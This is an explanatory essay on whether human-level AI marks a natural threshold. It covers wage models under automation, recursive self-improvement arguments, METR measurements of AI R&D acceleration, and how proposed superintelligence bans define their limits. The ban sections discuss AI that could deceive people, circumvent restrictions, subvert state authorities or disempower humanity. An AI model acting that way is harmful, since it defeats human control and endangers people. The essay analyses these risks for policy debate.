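Economists' standard reply to the fear that a superior competitor leaves nothing for anyone else to do goes back to David Ricardo. He argued two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The gains depend on comparative advantage, which a producer has in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than it would for another producer.

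Suppose an economy has two goods, X and Y. An hour of computing on a specialised chip yields 100 units of X or 20 units of Y, while an hour of human work yields one unit of either. The chip is far better at both. But making a unit of Y on the chip means making five fewer units of X, while a person who makes a unit of Y makes only one fewer unit of X. People therefore have the comparative advantage in Y.

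Now suppose the economy has ten chip-hours and 100 human hours, and wants 100 units of Y.

| Who makes the 100 units of Y | What the others do | Units of X |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | People do nothing | 500 |
| Chips | People make X | 600 |
| People | Chips make X | 1,000 |

Having people make Y instead of leaving them idle doubles the output of X, even though a chip could make Y twenty times faster. Their work frees chips to make X, where the chips' advantage over people is even larger.

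So people keep their jobs in this economy, but their wages are capped. A buyer can always get a unit of Y from a chip in one twentieth of an hour, so an hour of human work on Y can't earn more than one twentieth of the price of a chip-hour. That cap is $20 an hour if a chip-hour costs $400, and ten cents if it costs $2.

The machine is equally superior in both cases, so the 200-fold difference in the ceiling comes from the price of computing, which depends on how scarce chips are and what else people want to use them for. The ceiling also doesn't drop suddenly when the machine overtakes the worker. If a $400 chip-hour yields 0.9 units of Y, slightly less than a person makes in an hour, the ceiling is $444. If it yields 1.1 units, the ceiling is $364.

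A wage of ten cents an hour would buy more than it seems to, because prices would be lower too. When chips make both goods at $2 an hour, competition lowers the price of X to two cents and the price of Y to ten cents. An hour's wage at the ceiling then buys one unit of Y or five units of X. It buys exactly the same amounts when chips cost $400 an hour, and a person working without machines could make only one unit of either in that time. Workers lose when they buy things chips can't make. Renting a room for $10 a day takes half an hour of work at $20 an hour, but 100 hours at ten cents an hour. Rents might fall as tenants became poorer, unless the owners of data centres wanted the land.

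### Wages after machines can do every task

The economist Pascual Restrepo derives the general form of this result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines AGI more strictly than Genewein and colleagues do, as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. Under these two assumptions, wages can't rise above the cost of the computing needed to replicate the worker's output, as in the example with X and Y.

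Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while arts and crafts probably aren't. He shows that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, even where people have the comparative advantage. In the example, people would specialise in Y while chips made X, but the number of chips keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. The economy soon has far more X but no more Y, and if Y is a bottleneck, the economy can keep growing only if chips make Y too. People may still make Y alongside the chips, but they would have to match the chips' price.

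Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but this doesn't lead to rising wages, because the work stays human only as long as it is too cheap to justify the computing needed to automate it. Labour's share of income falls toward zero as total income grows.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He reasons that some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy can't pay them less. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land, its workers have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages and land income together would still rise, but that gain may not reach workers who own no land. He also thinks that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. I would guess that the weak point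 is the timing of that expansion, since data centres can bid for land long before anyone finds a substitute for it.

His two possible paths to AGI matter more for whether human-level performance is a natural boundary. If computing power is the constraint, wages for each skill change smoothly. If know-how is the constraint and computing is plentiful, wages can jump. When machines learn the last task that people with a given skill can do, those people's wages necessarily drop, because they lose the premium they earned for work that nobody could automate.

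### A collapse before the last task

Wages can also collapse while machines still can't do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. All the tasks contribute to a single final product and substitute poorly for one another, so an economy can't make up for a shortage of cooks with extra accountants.

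The table applies their formula to an economy with a fixed stock of ten units of machinery per unit of labour and tasks that are especially hard to substitute. Wages and output both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 87% | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| 91% | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 11.0 |

At first, automation makes workers more valuable, because they concentrate on tasks that the economy needs and machines can't do. But as fewer of these tasks remain, workers crowd into them. By the time machines can do 91 percent of tasks, labour is no longer scarce, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of machinery, and the wage has fallen by 85 percent. Automating the remaining 9 percent has no further effect on the wage.

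The point of collapse depends on how much machinery there is. With k units of machinery for each unit of labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do a share k/(1 + k) of the tasks. That share is 91 percent for ten units, 99 percent for a hundred and 99.9 percent for a thousand. If people build machines fast enough, wages can keep rising until machines can do almost every task, then fall suddenly when they can do the last one. This is the nearest thing in economic theory to a jump at the human level. It happens because adding machines raises the pay of people whose work machines can't do, and this effect ends when no such work is left.

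Korinek and Suh's results depend on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, because a brain can only do so much computing, every task is automated at some point and wages collapse, however much people save. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to move on to, wages can rise forever. In a mixed case, a burst of automation lowers wages until the stock of machinery catches up, and then they recover. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that wages may fall if automation goes too fast, even if it never reaches every task.

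The basic model treats all workers as identical, so the median worker and the best one are the same. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, automation devalues most workers' labor while a shrinking group of superstars earns rising wages. AI that surpassed the best individual would then end the high pay of a group that was already tiny.

### Good enough, and better but unwanted

A restaurant might need a picture for its menu. An illustrator would make one worth $300 to the restaurant and charge $200, while an AI system would make one worth $150 and charge $1. The restaurant would come out $100 ahead with the illustrator and $149 ahead with the AI system, so it would choose the worse picture. An AI system can therefore displace people by charging less, without matching the expert, let alone the best individual. The haircutting machine that AI Impacts imagined would displace hairdressers in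 the same way.

Chess shows that people can also keep a role long after machines surpass them. Leading players still make a living because spectators want to watch people play. Far fewer follow engine tournaments, though the chess is better. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that societies choose to keep human, such as that of priests and judges, and calculate that enough of it could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Restrepo expects live performance and hospitality to last for similar reasons. Such work may support few people, however, since chess spectators concentrate on a few stars and most strong players can't make a living from the game.

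For some years after chess engines surpassed the best human players, people could still improve on the engines' play. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed their success to a better method of working with the machines. Mixed teams went on beating unaided engines in such events into the 2010s. As engines improved, overruling them was more often a mistake, and human help gradually lost its value. A person now adds next to nothing to the strongest engines.

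### Prices, freelance work and jobs

If wages can't rise above what it costs to have a machine do the work, the recent fall in that cost is alarming. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science for an estimated 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

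At that rate, the ceiling would fall 200-fold, from $20 to ten cents, in about two years and a month. The fall would probably be slower for real jobs. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and they find that the fall slows to about five-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. One of their readers points out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to sign it off, none of which will necessarily get cheaper at the same speed.

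Computing power is also still scarce, which holds wages up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. It is hard to say how long the scarcity will last. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running, but this is an upper bound that assumes cheap models.

The best direct test of competition is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 percent for two other recent models, its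 own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That is a very fast rise. The comparison is with the professional who did the job, a much lower bar than the best in the field, and the freelancer still did better on 59 percent of the projects. The index leaves out price, so it understates the pressure on freelancers where a client would accept slightly worse work for a fraction of the money. It probably overstates that pressure where the client has to work out which results are bad.

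Employment figures are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, which a former US commerce secretary co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings open to beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while across the whole economy it barely changed.

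The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since white-collar employment began to fall two and a half years before the best agent could finish one in forty freelance projects to a professional standard. AI can therefore hardly have caused the early decline by doing whole jobs. The figures for beginners look more like an effect of AI, and beginners are the people furthest from peak human ability.

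### The last task that somebody needs

The top of the human range is a poor candidate for a natural boundary where wages are concerned. Suppose AI becomes better than every surgeon except the ten best in the world. Those ten can charge very high fees, while the other surgeons already earn no more than the AI costs. When AI passes the ten as well, their fees collapse, but hardly anyone else's income changes. Most people start competing with AI when it reaches their own level of skill, or earlier if it is cheap enough.

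People may lose their bargaining power more abruptly. Restrepo observes that if half the population stopped working today, the economy would collapse, and that after AGI it would not. If AI did everything except repair power lines, the people who could repair them could bring the economy to a halt by refusing, and any government would have to take them seriously. They would lose that power as soon as machines could do the repairs well enough to keep the lights on, even if the machines were worse at it than the average line worker.

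Such a boundary would be real, and it would resemble the jump that Korinek and Suh find when machines learn the last task. But it depends on the last essential job that only people can do. A machine may become able to do that job long after it has surpassed the best mathematicians, or without surpassing anyone at the job itself. Because AI develops unevenly, the job could well be a physical one that millions of ordinary people do competently.

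## Whether AI that improves AI creates its own threshold

Oversight, correction and competition all depend on how an AI system compares with the people around it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect a boundary at the human level even if nobody were watching the system or competing with it. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has four steps:

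1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

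People build AI, so as long as someone is better at designing it than any machine, human ability limits how fast it improves. Once a machine is the best designer, that limit rises with every new machine. This is the strongest case for a boundary at the human level, because better tools for human overseers would not move that boundary.

Each step of Good's argument after the definition has a gap. AI research is only partly intellectual, since it also requires training models and running experiments on expensive chips. Good also compares the machine with one person at a time, while the leading AI companies employ thousands, so a machine could outperform each of them and still achieve less than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine could make up the difference, if there are enough chips.

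The last step of Good's argument has the most serious gap. Suppose people build a machine with an ability of 100 on some scale, and it designs one that reaches 110. If each later gain is half the size of the one before, the following machines reach 115, 117.5 and 118.75. This can continue forever, with every machine designing a better one, but none will reach 120, so Good's premises could all be true without any explosion.

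### How much each gain returns

Whether AI that improves AI leads to an explosion depends on the size of each gain compared with the last. If each gain triggers another r times its size, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the first gain when r is below 1, and it grows without limit when r is 1 or more. The total number of neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction follows the same formula.

Researchers can measure r using algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a model can do with a given amount of computing. In that case, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The pace of progress then depends on r as follows.

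| r | Total effect of a first gain of 1 | Time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 times as long |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.08 times as long |
| 1 | no limit | equally long |
| 1.25 | no limit | 0.87 times as long |
| 2 | no limit | 0.71 times as long |

At r = 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much research as the previous one, so a workforce twice as large takes twice as long. At r = 2, each doubling requires only 1.41 times as much research, so progress keeps speeding up. If the first doubling took six months, the formula would reach infinity after about 20 months. No physical process can do that, but the formula could describe the early part of the process.

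### Why the threshold need not be at the human level

AI matching human researchers and r reaching 1 are separate events, though they are easy to confuse. The value of r depends on how much of the research AI does, how quickly good ideas run out, and how much research depends on experiments.

Suppose r would be 1.5 if AI did all the research and needed no experiments. If AI does only a share of the work, and extra effort on that share can partly make up for the rest, r falls roughly in proportion to the share. It then reaches 1 when AI does two thirds of the work, while people are still better at the remaining third. If labour and experiments matter equally and the chips for experiments are fixed, r falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and there is no runaway even if AI does all the research better than any human.

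So the feedback threshold could come before human parity, after it, or never. If extra effort can't make up for the third of the work that people still do, the process can never run more than three times as fast as before, however good AI becomes at the rest. But if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, the fixed stock of chips limits progress less. In Luuk's simulation, physical tests and permissions limited how much intelligence could speed up discovery, which suggests similar constraints outside computing.

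### Eth and Davidson against Thorstad

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that runaway AI progress is possible without any more chips. They compare past improvements in algorithms with the research effort behind them and conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI does the research.

It is hard to estimate r because research effort is hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows three-fold to six-fold a year, which is 1.6 to 2.6 doublings. If research effort doubled each year, r would be between 1.6 and 2.6. If effort quadrupled, r would be between 0.8 and 1.3. The number of researchers has grown more slowly than the computing power they use, so the estimate depends heavily on how far an analyst counts experiments as effort.

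Eth and Davidson also consider two bottlenecks. Training a new model from scratch takes months, which would limit the number of generations in a year, and testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. They think there may be ways around both. For example, a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, which would slow progress somewhat without stopping it.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would accelerate for long enough to leave people far behind. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually apply. One of his examples is computer chips, where economists found that doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

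That example supports his case less than it seems to. Chip density doubled about 21 times in the roughly four decades the economists studied, while research effort doubled a little more than four times, which implies an r of about 5. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find even while each doubling of research effort yields several doublings of chip density.

Thorstad's better argument is that exponential growth in computing often produces only steady growth in performance. Chess programs, for example, needed computers that became many thousands of times faster to keep their ratings rising steadily. Efficiency might therefore run away while the abilities that people care about rise much more slowly. Eth and Davidson's calculation can't settle this, because it counts doublings of efficiency and doesn't measure how much ability each doubling adds. But their claim is more modest than the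 one Thorstad attacks. A runaway that lasted two years and then hit physical limits would be consistent with both his view and theirs, and it could still be very dangerous.

### Other routes past the human level

Genewein and colleagues think AI could get from the level of the median human to superintelligence in four ways. One is feedback, in which AI improves AI. Developers could also scale up existing methods, find a fundamentally new method, or combine many AI systems into collectives that achieve more than any member. These routes could all operate at once.

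If effective computing power keeps growing about tenfold a year, it will be ten billion times larger in a decade. For every copy of an AI system that runs today, developers could then, in principle, run more copies than there are people. None of this requires AI to do any research, so AI could far exceed people through scaling alone, without crossing a feedback threshold.

Genewein and colleagues also list reasons why growth might slow. Developers could run short of good training data, or investors could stop increasing their spending by 2.5 times a year. More advanced systems might need far more computing, and companies might use much of the new capacity for other things, such as defending against cyberattacks. Current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. Tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, though this would increase the pressure to automate them.

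They say recursive improvement could, in principle, produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They add that in finite systems, friction usually slows such growth into an S-curve long before the curve becomes vertical. Nobody knows at what point AI research would slow in this way. They also note that feedback doesn't need full automation, since AI that prepares better training data for its successors already provides some. They therefore doubt that human-level AI would bring a single transformation, and think a series of them is more likely.

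### How long a task AI can finish

The evaluator METR published two reports in November 2026 relevant to how close AI research is to running without people. In one, METR updates its measure of time horizons. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted, and records how long the people took. A system's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the system works, and a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean the system could replace a person for 27 hours.

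Kinniment and colleagues report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now manage up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, it would reach a working month of 160 hours in about nine months and a working year in under two years.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans shifts the doubling time by less than 10 percent but could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as half-hour tasks, so early progress over that range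 was easier than it looked. Beyond half an hour, each doubling of length added about the same difficulty. All of the growth since March 2025 has been beyond half an hour, which is reassuring about the reliability of the recent trend.

Extrapolating from these tasks to research is riskier. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that AI performs worse when people judge its work as a whole. METR's new tests included some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

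Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that benchmarks imply with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. Researchers don't hand over a random sample of their work, and some of what they ask for may be impossible, so the true gap could be smaller. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate.

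Coding agents' success rates have also risen at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

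### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress using Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

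Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed overall, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable analyses of the data give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

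Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says that much of what it saw has several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, and that only the internal models rule this out. Some outside evidence is consistent with METR's findings. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but attributed them to reasoning models, which changed what companies build and not necessarily who does the research.

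Doubling the pace of progress seems to take much more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that because training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. She settles on roughly ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Kwa (2026) starts instead from the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day, and infers only that researchers are more than twice as productive. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

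Cotra warns that this could compound very quickly. It could, but a doubled pace doesn't show that r has reached 1. If chips and staff grow steadily, feedback multiplies the resulting progress in algorithms by 1/(1 − r), so an r between 0.5 and 0.67 would eventually make progress two to three times as fast as before. The early stage of a runaway would look the same. To distinguish the two, METR would need to check whether the pace keeps rising after accounting for growth in chips and staff, and one year of data is too short for that.

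Anthropic's safety policy treats acceleration separately from human parity. Its acceleration threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In May, METR (2026) had objected that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

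### Which line comes first

Good's threshold is better described as the ability to do AI research without people than as being better than every human. An AI system could drive the feedback loop of AI improving AI without being able to write a good novel or argue a case in court, and those skills alone would not speed up AI progress, even at a superhuman level. Some of the proposed bans therefore list research automation separately.

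AI will almost certainly do AI research without people by the time it outperforms them at everything, because "everything" includes AI research. This could happen much earlier, because much of the research consists of writing code and running experiments whose results a computer can score, and AI improves fastest at tasks of that kind.

AI has not reached that threshold yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's agents as reaching the level of a research intern, who carries out well-defined tasks under direction. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own, but people still chose the priorities and which results to pursue. Agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The two agents that Epoch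 AI left to invent a training method on their own also fell far short of human researchers.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision. People would still be needed mostly to judge which questions are worth asking, a skill that is hard to train in AI because nobody can score it quickly. But AI could do research without people even if it chose questions less well than the best scientist. With enough chips to test a thousand ideas, a mediocre judge may find more good ones than an excellent judge who has time to test only ten.

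## How proposed bans word the line

Five texts, none of them law, have shaped the debate over prohibiting superintelligence: an open letter, an essay, a bill in the US Congress, a bill in the UK Parliament and a draft treaty. All five are meant to stop AI that people couldn't control, but only the letter and part of the American bill set the limit by comparing AI with people.

### All humans, essentially all tasks

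The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, comes closest to drawing the line at the top of the human range. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Each qualifier raises the threshold. "All humans" requires outperforming the best person at each task, "essentially all" excludes systems that do so on only some tasks, and "significantly" adds a margin. An AI system that beat every mathematician, hacker and debater but planned research no better than a student would not meet this definition.

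It is not clear whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together, which would be a much higher bar.

The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports building it. They don't say who would decide when these conditions are met. That omission is fair in an open letter meant to show that people with very different politics want a limit. A law against *developing* superintelligence has a further problem, because the superintelligence doesn't exist when the offence takes place. Prosecutors would have to rely on the developer's intentions, which is easy only if the company has announced them, or on some sign that a project is heading toward superintelligence, which much of the wording in the two bills tries to specify.

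### Three properties at once

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes stopping development before any system is high in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reads the "A" in AGI as "autonomous". Autonomy is how far a system can pursue a goal without direction, generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and intelligence is how well it does them.

His reason is that a system lacking one of these properties can still be a tool. AlphaFold is extremely capable but works only on proteins, and a driverless car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot that knows a great deal and waits for questions is general but not very autonomous. People combine all three properties, which is why an employer can give a person a whole job instead of a list of steps. A machine that does too can take a person's place, and it can act on plans of its own that its operators didn't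 foresee. For Aguirre, then, the comparison with people matters mainly because they combine these properties and only partly because of how capable they are.

This is more likely than a test score to mark a change in kind, because adding autonomy to a capable system can abruptly change what it does in the world. But each property comes in degrees, and nobody can enforce a ban until "high" is defined by a number. Aguirre therefore adds caps on computing power of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one.

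In September 2026 he published different wording, which the cognitive scientist Marcus quotes with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). It would allow narrow tools to continue, along with systems well below "the current frontier" in software development, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can align and control them. Regulators would now compare a new AI system with existing ones instead of with people, which is easier because both systems can take the same test. But if "current" means the frontier on the day of the comparison, every system the authority approves raises the limit for the next one.

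### What happened to "match or exceed"

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, in the Senate as S. 5493. Its definition of superintelligence appears to have changed in between. Their early summary defined it to include any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to have such capabilities.

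Press accounts of the introduced bill describe a higher bar. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) uses the phrase "exceeds human cognition across domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) says the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. None of the three mentions matching human performance, so the bill seems to have dropped that part of the test.

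The choice of word could determine whether a ban covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. AGI usually means AI that matches people, so under the September summary he came close to admitting that OpenAI had just released a banned product. If a system has to exceed people in most domains to be banned, OpenAI could reasonably dispute that the model qualifies.

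Neither version specifies which people the system is compared with. Suppose a regulator tests a system on 100 tasks, and it beats the median person on 80, a typical expert on 55 and the best individual on 20. It exceeds human performance on most tasks if the comparison is with the median person or the expert, but not if it is with the best individual. The result also depends on which tasks are included. If the regulator adds 15 long planning tasks and the system loses to the expert on all of them, it beats the expert on 55 of 115 tasks, or 48 percent, which is no longer most.

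The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, a test that needs no comparison with human performance. This test fits the sponsors' reasons better. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Sanders wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban those "too powerful to control". Both reasons are about control, and a system could exceed people in most domains and remain controllable, or become uncontrollable without exceeding them. But nobody can safely run this test, so officials would have to infer the answer from narrower abilities, such as hacking.

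### Six traits, any one of which is enough

The bill also lists six precursor capabilities, which it treats as signs that a prohibited system is near. In the text Schlangen quotes in Reason, a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also reports the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and for a system to modify its own functions. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of the six, including inside a company.

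These traits have little to do with peak human ability. Ordinary people deceive one another every day, and a competent novice can hack a badly protected computer. If the deception trait is as broad as Roll Call describes it, it could cover a poker program, because good poker involves bluffing.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, defined, according to Stan, as any system trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The ban on the six traits would be permanent.

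Fortune reports that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar is already talking about a narrower bill. Schlangen reports that Casar wrote "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement by AI) in November and later said that such a "skinny bill" might win some Republican support. The bill he cites as a model uses the term once and doesn't define it.

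### A line drawn around the state

The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. The details here come from ControlAI's draft, which predates Sobel's presentation, so the version before Parliament may differ.

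ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence without comparing AI with people. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage British national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system of modest intelligence could meet that definition if it was good at hiding, while one that was better at chemistry than every scientist might not if it had no way of acting against the authorities.

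The draft compares the system with an organisation, as is usual when somebody has to stop a threat. But because "or" links the verbs, the system doesn't have to be able to defeat the army. Being able to get around the police is enough, if that lets it do serious damage to national security. Many cases will therefore depend on the word "serious", which the draft doesn't define.

Alongside its definition, the draft lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A system must be able to do these things independently, but it still qualifies if a person's involvement is nominal or limited to carrying out its instructions. The draft's definition of manipulation is more careful than the American bill's reported wording on deception. It covers persuading people to take actions that a reasonable person would expect to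 cause serious harm, and it exempts opinions and expression protected by human rights law. The AI systems that out-argued champion debaters would not meet this definition based on that experiment alone, because they changed opinions and the size of donations.

ControlAI's draft also treats these skills differently from the American bill. It makes it an offence to work on materially improving one of them, but not merely to possess a system that has one. The draft treats such work as helping to develop superintelligence, punishable by up to life in prison. An expert would judge an improvement "material" if it meaningfully increased the system's capacity. If someone's work had led to a material improvement, the court would presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, but prosecutors would still need to show that the person had not given that risk due consideration.

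The line therefore depends on the system the developer starts from. This avoids the question of where the human level is, but it could also restrict ordinary progress. A company that trains its model to find bugs in software will probably make it better at finding bugs to exploit. To deal with this, the draft tells the government to require developers to manage abilities that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill, but it doesn't explain how a company could get the first improvement without the second.

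Automating AI research is a separate offence with the same maximum penalty. It applies when AI systems act with "material autonomy", which means that they set or strongly influence the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved these before each material stage. The draft discounts a person's perfunctory involvement in its rule on precursor skills but not in its rule on research, so a researcher who approved every stage without reading the plans might keep the company within the law.

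### A limit on computing power

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote the draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence by its capacity to destroy humanity, much as the American bill does in its alternative test. But the definition has little effect on what a laboratory may do, because the binding rule caps training at 10^24 operations, with official monitoring of training between 10^22 and 10^24.

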